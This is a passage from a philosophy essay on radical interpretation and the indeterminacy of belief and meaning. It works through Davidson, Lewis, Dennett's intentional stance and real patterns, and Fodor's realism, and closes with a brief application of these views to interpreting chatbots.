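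Davidson extends charity to desires as well. The interpreter should find needs and values that she shares, or can imagine sharing if she had the other person's history. Suppose she is interpreting the woman who would not buy the bridge ticket, has seen the same news as the woman, and puts the chance that the bridge will open at 55 per cent. Other things being equal, she should credit the woman with a similar credence and explain the refusal by loyalty to the family's ferry, which is easy enough to sympathise with. Charity would lead her to interpret the woman as a loyalist rather than a doubter, even when the woman's prices fit both. Davidson would deny that this is a mere guess, because he thinks an ascription is correct when it belongs to the best interpretation of everything the woman does and would do, and charity is part of what "best" means.

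### Rival theories as rival scales

Even after the interpreter applies charity, several theories may fit the evidence equally well. Davidson counts this as indeterminacy because he thinks meaning is essentially public. On this view, as Gross (2012) puts it in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, the evidence available to a radical interpreter exhausts the facts about what a speaker means. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig could not find a persuasive argument for this premise in Davidson's work.

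Davidson compares theories that interpret a speaker equally well to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The same afternoon is 20 degrees on one scale and 68 on the other, and it makes no sense to ask which number is the real temperature. On both scales, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, since in Fahrenheit these are the steps from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86. But whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Davidson takes meaning to be whatever stays the same across all the equally good theories.

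The comparison works well for reference. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, notes that Davidson agrees with Quine about the inscrutability of reference. Suppose we take "Rome" to refer to the spot a hundred miles south of Rome, and "is a city" to apply to spots a hundred miles south of cities. "Rome is a city" is then true in the same circumstances as before. If we shift every name and predicate in this way, no sentence changes its truth value in any circumstances. (Any one-to-one pairing of things would do, which matters near the South Pole, where there is no spot a hundred miles further south.) This avoids the difficulty that Evans raised for rabbit parts, because "white house" now applies to spots a hundred miles south of white houses, as it should. Since each sentence is true in the same circumstances on the shifted theory as on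 the ordinary one, nobody who used the shifted theory would misunderstand a speaker or misjudge whether she was right.

It is harder to treat rival theories of a speaker's beliefs and meanings like different temperature scales. Suppose a speaker says "Emeralds are blue". On one theory, her word "blue" means blue, and she has a false belief about emeralds. On another, her word covers the colour that emeralds have, and her belief is true. Ian Hacking and William Child object that the theories differ in more than scale. Reports of 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit can both be true of the same temperature, but these two theories disagree about whether the speaker has made a mistake. According to Gross, Lepore and Ludwig object that the interpreter would have to treat certain sentences of her own language as equivalent when she knows they are not.

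Davidson could reply that a sentence is true or false only in a language. The speaker's sentence is then false in the language the first theory ascribes to her and true in the language the second ascribes to her, so there is no contradiction. But this reply leaves open whether she is wrong about the colour of emeralds.

A better reply is that further evidence will normally separate the two theories, as it did with the bull. If she also says that grass is blue, she probably uses "blue" more broadly than we do. If she has only read about emeralds and expects them to match the sky, she is probably mistaken. The critics' objection requires a speaker for whom all such evidence supports both theories equally. Charity makes that less likely, since a theory on which she makes one more mistake must do better elsewhere to be equally good, perhaps by giving her words simpler meanings. But nobody has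 said how much simplicity makes up for one mistake, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that charity can be stated precisely at all. So Davidson cannot show that such ties never occur. If one did, a jeweller would have to decide whether to correct the speaker or learn how she uses the word, and the comparison with temperature would not help him. Dennett rejects the comparison for a related reason. He thinks rival interpretations can differ in substance and still both be right.

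## Lewis: further constraints rule out serious indeterminacy

Davidson's interpreter works from the sentences a speaker holds true or would prefer to be true. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows himself far more evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him in particular. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, where each particle in his body is and has been, and what would have happened in other circumstances. From this we must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

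### What makes it true that Karl believes something

Lewis's question about Karl is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. The all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising that question. Like Quine, Lewis assumes that only the physical facts could settle what a person believes, wants or means. But he hopes they leave much less open than Quine thought, because only some interpretations of the physical facts count as ascribing beliefs and desires.

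Our common-sense theory of persons, the mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions normally go together, excludes the others. Lewis thinks that this theory defines "belief" and "desire", much as a theory in physics can define the terms it introduces. A system of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the theory. It is a separate, empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system, and Lewis thinks this claim is so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

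This gives charity a new foundation. Ellis's objection to Davidson was that a person might have beliefs no interpreter could recover. Lewis can answer that charity is part of what we mean by "belief", so it applies whether or not anyone is interpreting Karl.

### The six constraints

Lewis proposes six principles that an interpretation of Karl should satisfy. He allows that some may be redundant and that he may have missed others.

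The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out with decision theory. The way Karl behaves at a given moment must have at least as high an expected utility as any other way he might have behaved, given the credences and utilities we ascribe to him. "Behaviour" here means bare movement, such as Karl's fingers following a certain path. Signing a cheque doesn't count, because it already involves an intention. Lewis answers the objection that ordinary people know no decision theory by saying that the theory, without its frills, only systematises platitudes about preference and choice.

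Rationalization alone leaves many combinations of belief and desire open, because the doubter, the woman who dislikes gambling and the ferry loyalist all have good reasons to refuse the bridge ticket. Lewis therefore adds a Principle of Charity, which requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. We have to judge this by our own opinions, since, as Lewis suggests, it would be no better to go by opinions we don't hold.

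A crude version of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow. But Karl's life may have given him no reason to share them, or may have misled him. Lewis suggests an improvement that compares how Karl and we arrived at our views. There should be a common inductive method M, which leads from evidence to beliefs, and a common system of basic values V, which leads from beliefs to desires, such that:

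M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

Suppose we have read the engineers' report on the bridge and put the chance of its opening at 55 per cent, but the woman has heard only rumours of cracked concrete. Under crude charity, we would assign her our own credence and explain her refusal by distaste or loyalty. With improved charity, we would assign her the credence we would have reached from the rumours alone. If that is about 30 per cent, she is a doubter who has made an understandable mistake. The same goes for desires. If she cares about her family's livelihood as we care about ours, and believes that a bridge will ruin the family ferry, she will want the bridge to stay shut. We may want it to open, but her desire and ours come from the same value.

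The match need only be approximate, because upbringing affects how people reason and what they value. Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly what effects such training has, so Lewis warns against applying the principle too strictly.

The other four principles concern language. Under Truthfulness, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, and should come to believe there is one when he hears others shout it. He should also believe that others have the same habits and expect him to have them too. Under Generativity, a finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all his sentences. Under the Manifestation Principle, Karl should normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy. Under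 the Triangle Principle, if a sentence of his and a sentence of ours have the same truth conditions, he must believe or desire what they express to the same degree.

### Minds before words

In Lewis's reconstruction of Davidson's early method, the interpreter finds Karl's beliefs and meanings together from the sentences he holds true, then works out his desires from his behaviour, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Lewis objects that this method relies too heavily on speech, because it uses the rest of Karl's behaviour to find his desires but not his beliefs.

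Lewis prefers to work out beliefs and desires first, using everything Karl does and all the evidence he has received. At this stage, Lewis treats speech as just more movement to rationalise. If Davidson's Kurt takes an umbrella and leaves his snow boots by the door, we can conclude that he believes it is raining before we consider what "Es regnet" means. If Kurt were short-sighted and had mistaken the rain for snow, he would have put on the boots. His meanings then follow from his beliefs and desires about speaking and listening, with the help of Truthfulness and Generativity.

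Lewis suspects that Davidson's problem may be severely indeterminate by itself but have a fairly determinate solution once we add the constraints it leaves out. Davidson's later use of preferences partly met this criticism, but these were still preferences between sentences. Lewis calls the order in which the interpreter works a side issue. It matters less than it seems, because an all-knowing interpreter could test every complete interpretation against all six principles.

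### The indeterminacy that Lewis accepts

Lewis concedes that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what the words in them refer to, which was Quine's point about rabbits and rabbit stages. He also accepts that indeterminacy can arise when no interpretation fits all the constraints. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. One interpretation might make better sense of the thefts, another might give the thief more reasonable values, and perhaps neither is the better compromise.

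Lewis denies that two interpretations could both fit every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants or what his sentences mean. Anyone who proved that the constraints found so far allow this, Lewis writes, "will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo and offers no proof.

The credo is reasonable if common sense defines belief and desire. According to common sense, a woman who hopes that some children will be fed plainly differs from one who hopes that they will be poisoned. A list of constraints that doesn't distinguish the two has presumably left out part of common sense. Quine could reply that common sense is wrong to hold that there is a fact here, and Lewis has no argument that would persuade him.

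The credo also covers only interpretations that fit perfectly, and real people's behavior does not allow a perfect fit. Lewis knew this. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) quotes a letter in which he says that ideal rationality takes so much memory and calculation that we cut corners. Any indeterminacy in real people's attitudes is therefore likely to come from compromise, as in the thief's case, and Lewis gives no reason to think that the best compromises always resemble one another.

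### Perverse interpretations that fit

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) himself describes wildly different interpretations that make equal sense of everything a person would do. He distinguishes principles of fit from principles of charity or "humanity". An interpretation fits if, after any course of evidence, the person would do what has the highest expected utility according to that interpretation. Lewis argues that fit alone would permit absurd ascriptions of belief and desire.

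We can call two possible worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and does the same things in both, however much they differ elsewhere. Fit depends only on the total credence that a group of equivalent worlds receives and on the average utility within the group. We can therefore swap the credences and utilities of two equivalent worlds without affecting fit. Suppose a woman can give money to feed children abroad and will never hear what becomes of it.

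| What happens | Reasonable interpretation: credence and utility | Perverse interpretation: credence and utility |
|---|---|---|
| She gives, and the children are fed | 0.45 and 10 | 0.05 and −10 |
| She gives, and the food poisons them | 0.05 and −10 | 0.45 and 10 |
| She does not give | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 and 0 |

On the reasonable interpretation, she is 90 per cent sure that if she gives, the children will be fed. Giving therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and not giving has 0. The perverse interpretation produces the same numbers, so both predict that she will give. But on the perverse one she is almost sure that the food will poison the children, and she hopes that it will. We can't settle the matter by asking her, because her answer is part of her behaviour and is the same in both worlds. Imagining that she hears news of the children doesn't help either, because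 worlds in which she hears news belong to other groups and keep their original numbers. On the perverse interpretation, she wants the children poisoned as long as she never hears of it.

Hilary Putnam had raised a similar problem about words. On the view Lewis calls global descriptivism, our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true. Putnam argued that almost any world with enough things in it would then make any consistent theory true. For example, "There are unicorns" could be true because "unicorn" applied to teacups, with "horse", "horn" and the other words reinterpreted to match. Even our best theory could then hardly be false, whatever the world was like. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds this incredible and concludes that something else must constrain what words refer to.

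Putnam objected that any such constraint, once stated, becomes one more sentence of our theory, and we can find an interpretation that makes it true too. Lewis replies that an interpretation must conform to the constraint, not merely make a statement of it true. Similarly, a visitor to a building site who must wear a hard hat does not comply by deciding that "hard hat" means his cloth cap. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this reply wholly persuasive. He explains that the theorist imposes the constraint from outside, and the speakers need not accept it or even think of it.

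### Green and grue

Lewis's constraint, which he takes from a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, concerns the things our words might refer to. For Lewis a property is a class of actual and possible things, so every collection, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. He complains that such properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). Natural properties are the few that mark real similarities. Naturalness comes in degrees, with silver things, metal things, green things and grue things forming successively less natural classes.

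The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Let us say that a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a speaker who has called all of them "green" has used the word exactly as she would have if it meant grue. Lewis thinks the word means green because green is the more natural property. Naturalness is not decisive, since an interpretation should also make much of what people say true. People can refer to grue things if they go out of their way, as Goodman did.

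Lewis applies naturalness to desires as well. He compares the desire for a long life with the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Anyone who knows that she was born on a Tuesday would act the same way on either desire. Other things being equal, we should credit her with the simple one. Lewis explains in a similar way why someone who has only ever added small numbers intends to add, rather than to follow a rule that gives strange results for large ones.

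This proposal has two gaps. First, the naturalness of a property depends on how simply we can define it from the perfectly natural ones, and Lewis had no theory of what makes a definition simple. He admitted this in a letter to the philosopher Paul Teller, quoted in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride 2019). Second, naturalness doesn't exclude every perverse interpretation. Being poisoned is as natural a property as being fed. The condition "as long as she never hears of it" makes the woman's supposed desire more complicated, but people do have desires like that, for instance about surprise parties. The reason to reject the perverse interpretation is that it gives her beliefs and values that nobody with her history could reasonably have, so Lewis still needs charity about evidence and basic values.

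### How much weight Lewis put on naturalness

On a common reading of Lewis, a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use, as if natural properties attracted words like magnets. Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* (2014) that there is no evidence Lewis ever held this view. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride reply by citing several letters, including one from 2001 in which Lewis says that thought and language can have fairly determinate content only if there is reference magnetism. Schwarz says in *Lewis on magnetism* that he is not convinced. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams treats global descriptivism as a simplified stand-in for Lewis's own account, which explains thought before language. The letters are good evidence that Lewis thought naturalness helps to fix what words refer to, but they leave open whether it does so directly or through what people believe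 and desire.

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* (2013), Weatherson defends the indirect route. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, charity favours interpretations on which people are reasonable, and their beliefs and desires then settle what their words mean. A woman who has examined a hundred green emeralds has good evidence that all emeralds are green. She has no good evidence that the unexamined ones are blue, as they would be if all emeralds were grue, so we have no reason to credit her with the belief that all emeralds are grue. On this account, the properties that matter are those from which we can reasonably generalise, and they need not appear in the laws of fundamental physics. Green does not appear in those laws, but it is reasonable to expect the next emerald to be green.

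The indirect route also protects Lewis from an objection by Robert Williams. Williams (2005) finds the appeal to naturalness well motivated but severely limited. As Weatherson explains the published version of the objection, one difficulty is that some mathematical structures are very natural. If meaning were just use plus naturalness, "The beer is in the fridge" could turn out to be a truth about a mathematical model. But when O'Leary says this, Daniels walks to the fridge. He has a reason to do so if he has learned where the beer is, but not if he has learned something about a mathematical model. Lewis's theory requires an interpretation to make sense of what hearers do, so Weatherson concludes that it rules out the mathematical reading.

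Elliott thinks naturalness mostly distracts from the rest of Lewis's view. He stresses that Lewis also limited which basic desires a person can have and which hypotheses she can find credible before she has any evidence. For instance, Lewis thought a basic desire for a saucer of mud was unintelligible.

Elliott also thinks the 1974 paper misleads readers into supposing that Karl has a belief simply because the best interpretation of his behaviour ascribes it to him. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states, most likely of the brain, that cause behaviour. Common sense identifies these states by their typical causes and effects in people generally. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers, Volume I*, compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. A faulty one in that state still has the number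 in the register, even though the state has the wrong effects in that machine. Karl may likewise believe himself a fool because he is in the state that constitutes this belief in most people, whatever his own behaviour suggests.

So the best scheme for interpreting human beings in general settles what Karl believes. Lewis accepts that if several schemes tie for best and disagree about him, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We could then credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the schemes assign him or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns.

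### Bubbles and good reasons

Williams returned to Lewis's perverse interpretations in 2016 with his "bubble puzzle". We swap each ordinary world with one that is the same inside the bubble of a person's own experience and action but empty outside it. A man who posts a letter to his daughter is then interpreted as believing that the letter will vanish once it is out of reach, and that any reply will appear from nowhere. The swap also changes the desires assigned to him, so that posting the letter still has the highest expected utility. On this interpretation, his credences are coherent and he acts rationally on them. Appealing to naturalness doesn't help much here either, because empty space is not gerrymandered.

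In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams answers that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best sense of her acts in the light of her experience. Making sense of her involves finding her not only consistent but also responsive to evidence and concerned with things worth caring about. An interpretation on which the letter-writer believes that the world stops at the edge of what he can see and touch does worse by this standard, because nothing in his experience gives him a reason to believe it.

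On Williams's account, perceptions and intentions get their content first, from their biological functions. The best interpretation then fixes beliefs and desires on that basis, and conventions among speakers fix the meanings of words. He does not need naturalness as a separate constraint on content, because a preference for green over grue follows from the standards of good inductive reasoning.

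Williams's account therefore requires facts about what people ought to believe and value that do not depend on anyone's interpretation, and it can be only as determinate as those facts. These standards would exclude the bubble and the poisoner, because no sensible person is like that. They may not help where both candidates are sensible. Suppose the ticket buyer's evidence made credences of 0.3 and 0.55 equally reasonable, and no further test separated the doubter from the ferry loyalist. Since it is reasonable both to doubt a builder's schedule and to side with one's family, Williams's theory would give no ground for choosing between the two.

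## Dennett: two different interpretations can be equally correct

Lewis's confidence that no serious indeterminacy remains applies only to interpretations that fit a person perfectly. Dennett thinks no interpretation ever fits perfectly, because people forget, tire and make mistakes. When an imperfect fit is the best available, he thinks two interpretations can disagree about what a person believes, and even about what she will do next, without either being closer to the truth.

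### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. We take the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. This always works in principle, but the calculation is infeasible for anything complicated. We take the design stance when we assume that a thing will do what it is designed to do. This lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and then we have to return to the physical stance.

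To take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. For example, a ferryman's daughter will know the timetable but probably not the number of rivets in the hull.

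The intentional stance is riskier than the physical and design stances but takes far less calculation. In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, says that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but he would have to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that avoids a crash five miles from the house. The listener's success would look like magic to him. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed an objective pattern in human behaviour.

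But if successful prediction is enough for belief, even a lectern may seem to have beliefs. We could correctly predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we gain nothing by this, since we already knew what the lectern would do. He does allow thermostats a minimal sort of belief. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that trigger explains the behaviour without any mention of beliefs. If it gets food in many different ways in response to many different signs, these behaviours may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring food. Bennett thinks we are entitled to say that the animal wants food and has beliefs about how to get it only in the second case.

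### A chess player made of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares the stances using John Conway's Game of Life. The game consists of a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, and every other cell will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, so anyone who applies it to every cell can predict the grid's future without error.

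Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. In principle, one could build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, from such parts. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres wide. The machine could run a chess program, and an observer could predict the program's next move in any of three ways.

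| Stance | What the observer follows | Work needed to predict a move | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | single cells | calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks | nothing |
| Design | gliders and eaters, or the computer's symbols and states | following the machine step by step | stray debris may break the machine |
| Intentional | chess positions and the aim of checkmate | finding a good move, perhaps in one's head | debris may break the machine, or the program may play badly |

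Dennett thinks the intentional stance saves just as much work when we predict what people will do. We can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but in practice we could not work this out from the light reaching his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves.

### When a pattern is real

The intentional stance works only because behaviour contains a pattern to exploit. To explain when such a pattern is real, Dennett starts with a simpler case, six printed frames that each have ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. It then changes some dots at random to add noise. In one frame the bars are nearly perfect, and in another there is so much noise that nobody could see them.

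Sending someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the frame has little noise, a shorter message can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in defining a series as random if no description of it is shorter than a complete listing. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses might see patterns that we miss, and those patterns would have been there all along.

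Information theory tells us how much shorter the message can be. If each dot has a chance n of being the wrong colour, the best possible code needs on average about 900 × H(n) bits for the exceptions, where

H(n) = −n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n).

Stating the rule for the bars takes a few dozen bits more.

| Chance that a dot is the wrong colour | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits needed for a complete listing |
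|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

By this test the bars are real even when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the rule saves no space, so including it makes the message slightly longer.

When we don't need an exact copy, we can choose how much noise to tolerate. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple rule for the bars and allows for its many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his own pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his simpler rule lets him place more bets. Dennett counts both patterns as real, and the choice between them depends on how quickly we need an answer and how dangerous mistakes would be.

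### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett then supposes that Brown and Jones are interpreting a person, Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires. But each idealises her, and so treats some of what she does as noise, and they disagree about what is noise. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

Suppose each interpreter has made 1,000 predictions about her. They agreed on 900, of which 800 came true, and both attribute their 100 shared failures to noise. They disagreed on the other 100, and each was right 50 times, so each made 850 correct predictions. Dennett adds that there need be no pattern in who was right that either could use to improve his interpretation.

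If Ella does kill herself, as Brown predicted, Dennett denies that this shows Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones can treat the suicide as noise, just as Brown did when he expected Ella to order the lobster and she ordered the steak. Interpreters cannot excuse every failure in this way. If Jones had to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, because of some fantasy that needed its own explanation, we should conclude that his interpretation was wrong. But a single wrong prediction, even about something this terrible, is compatible with a long record as good as Brown's.

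This is why Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature scales. Someone who uses Celsius and someone who uses Fahrenheit will never bet against each other on whether a lake will freeze, but Brown and Jones do make opposing bets. Their case also differs from that of the doubter and the ferry loyalist, whose prices for the two bridge tickets were identical. Brown and Jones have equal scores but make different predictions. Further evidence won't settle their dispute if it keeps favouring each of them equally often. Dennett thinks Davidson's position allows him to accept this, but Davidson would then have to grant that indeterminacy is not trivial.

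The conclusion that no deeper fact decides between the two interpretations depends on what beliefs are. Dennett takes beliefs to be patterns in what a person does and would do, and in this case there are two such patterns. Realists such as Jerry Fodor expect to find beliefs written in the brain, in which case examining the brain would settle which interpretation was right. Dennett says only that such indeterminacy is a real possibility if Fodor is wrong. He also argues that a clear pattern need not come from a clear original. He produces bars much like those in his frames by scattering dots most densely around five lines, then repeatedly picking three neighbouring dots and giving them all the majority's colour. Sharp edges appear although no step specifies them.

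Dennett grants that in Ella's last moments the evidence swings sharply towards Brown, for a few seconds at least. But he says that anyone who wanted to use such details earlier would have had to leave the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This is plausible about the months beforehand, when there may have been no fact about whether Ella was suicidal. It is less plausible about the final seconds, because both interpreters can see her pick up the gun and have to explain it. If Jones still denies that she intends to kill herself, his interpretation is close to the story about the chocolates.

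### One device, two sets of errors

Interpreters can also agree on every prediction and still disagree about what is noise. In a footnote, Dennett recalls an earlier discussion of two people who expect the same future behaviour from a device but interpret it as two different Turing machines. On each interpretation the device sometimes makes errors, but not the same ones. For example, a device for adding two numbers below 100 might print the correct sum when it is below 100 and otherwise leave off the leading 1, except that it prints 150 in full. One person could interpret it as doing ordinary addition, with errors on every sum of 100 or more except 150, while the other interprets it as adding modulo 100, with errors only when the sum is 150.

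| Input | Output | Read as an ordinary adder | Read as an adder that drops the hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 | 50 | correct | correct |
| 60 + 70 | 30 | error | correct |
| 80 + 70 | 150 | correct | error |

Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. One could reply that its maker's plans would answer it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, another realist, gives evolution a similar role for living things. Without an appeal to history like these, the device's behaviour does not determine which of its outputs are mistakes.

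### How likely is a lasting tie?

Dennett does not expect many cases like Ella's. In *True Believers* he says that radically different but equally good interpretations are a "practically negligible" worry for human beings. In "Self-Portrait" (1994), which Benzon (2018) quotes in *Dan Dennett on Patterns (and Ontology)*, he says that such rivals would arise "most improbably". He explains why with a code-breaking analogy that he credits to the computer scientist John McCarthy. If a code replaces each letter with another, a three-letter word could stand for "cat" or "dog", but a whole page will almost certainly make sense in only one way. Similarly, a person's behaviour over many years is very unlikely to fit two radically different interpretations equally well.

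The analogy counts against interpretations with nothing in common, but Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella believes and wants. They need to disagree only where her behaviour follows no clear pattern. Dennett says that the intentional stance gives no stable verdict when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and someone contemplating suicide may well be in such a state. So ties between interpretations that differ slightly seem fairly likely, even if ties between very different ones are not. Lewis's compulsive thief is a similar case.

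Even if the two interpretations predict equally well, they may not both be correct. Imagine a third interpreter who agrees with Brown and Jones when they agree with each other, and says "fifty-fifty" when they don't. We can penalise each forecast by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Brown is 80 per cent confident on the 100 disputed occasions and right on half of them, his average penalty is (0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.34. The third interpreter's penalty on those occasions is always 0.25, so her forecasts are better. On her interpretation, Ella was torn. Dennett could reply that her interpretation is more cumbersome, because she has to work out both of the others to know when to hedge. That is true, but it only makes her interpretation less convenient. So the Ella case supports the claim that neither man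 is uniquely right better than it supports the claim that both are right.

Philosophers now dispute whether to apply the same method to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach, on which a chatbot's desires depend on which beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Cases like Ella's could easily arise here. One interpreter might say that a chatbot wants to help its users, and another that it wants their approval, and both would mostly expect the same replies. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, had already recommended asking how well the stance predicts an AI system instead of whether the system really is an agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that success in the situations observed so far does not explain why the stance should also work in new ones. jbkjr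 agreed that this requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. The objection applies to Ella as well, since two interpretations that have scored equally so far may score differently when her life changes.

### Does compression admit too many patterns?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett has no way to separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder we can call noise. Scientists make use of this, as when oceanographers find in one set of sea-level measurements a bulge at the equator due to the earth's rotation, large hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides and winds.

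McAllister argues against using compression to test whether a pattern is real. Suppose an experiment's data contain two patterns, one produced by a structure in the world and the other by nothing. The first may give the shorter description of the data, but we could repeat the experiment with disturbances chosen so that the second does, although the structure works exactly as before. So the result of the test depends on whatever else affects the data. He also rejects predictive success as a test, because a pattern that fits new data less well than old data is still there with more noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that all patterns are real.

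This does not follow if we keep to Dennett's test, which excludes nearly every candidate pattern. If we choose the colours of 900 dots by tossing a coin and call the result a pattern, about half the dots in any given frame will be exceptions to it, and describing the frame as the pattern plus its exceptions will take longer than listing the dots. Dennett claims only that some descriptions save effort, not that they pick out separate causes, which is what McAllister wants from a test.

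But the test is still very easy to pass. If we shift the rule for the bars one dot to the right in a frame without noise, it is wrong at every edge, which is about one dot in ten. According to the table, it still saves over 400 bits, so the shifted bars are also a real pattern by Dennett's definition. Similarly, an interpretation that gets Ella slightly wrong may still describe a real pattern in her behaviour, so describing a real pattern cannot be enough to make an interpretation correct.

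*True Believers* sets a higher standard, on which a person believes something if the belief occurs in the best, most predictive interpretation of her. We could try to measure "best" by the total length of the rule and its exceptions. The original bars would easily beat the shifted ones. This measure would also rank Brown's and Jones's interpretations, which would tie only by coincidence.

Dennett can answer that total length is the wrong measure for most purposes, because it doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters. A friend who wants to keep Ella alive cares more about one wrong prediction about suicide than fifty about dinner, and should prefer Brown's interpretation. Someone cooking for her may do better with Jones's. Dennett accepts this consequence. He says it is up to the observer to choose between such patterns on practical grounds, although how well each interpretation predicts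 is objective.

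## Realists: facts other than behaviour settle the matter

When two interpretations predict a person equally well, Dennett concludes that neither is uniquely right, while realists about belief and desire conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to decide between them. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* illustrates the difference with an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla. If his rules leave several candidates for what she believes, he may say that her belief is indeterminate. A realist replies that if she has a definite belief, his rules have failed.

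The realist then has to say what makes the belief definite. Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan, John Searle and the defenders of phenomenal intentionality each appeal to a different kind of fact. We can compare their views by imagining two people who would do and say the same things in all circumstances, though their brains work differently. We also need to ask whether each kind of fact could itself be read in several ways, because it would then leave the choice between interpretations open.

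### Sentences in the brain

Fodor holds that people think in an inner language, the language of thought, whose sentences are states of the brain. A woman believes that it is raining if an inner sentence with that meaning is in her "belief box", and she wants it to rain if the sentence is in her "desire box". The boxes are roles that inner sentences play. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, explains that sentences fill these roles if they typically combine to cause actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Inner words get their meanings from regular causal links to things in the world. They tend to keep those meanings when the links fail, which is how false beliefs are possible. Fodor argued that reusable inner words also explain why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can think that the cat chased the dog.

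This seems to answer the perverse interpretation of Lewis's charity donor, on which she hopes the food will poison the children as long as she never hears of it. Suppose one inner word becomes active whenever she sees a child eat a good meal, and the same word occurs in the inner sentence that leads her to give. Fodor can then say that she wants the distant children to eat well, whatever other interpretations her behaviour allows.

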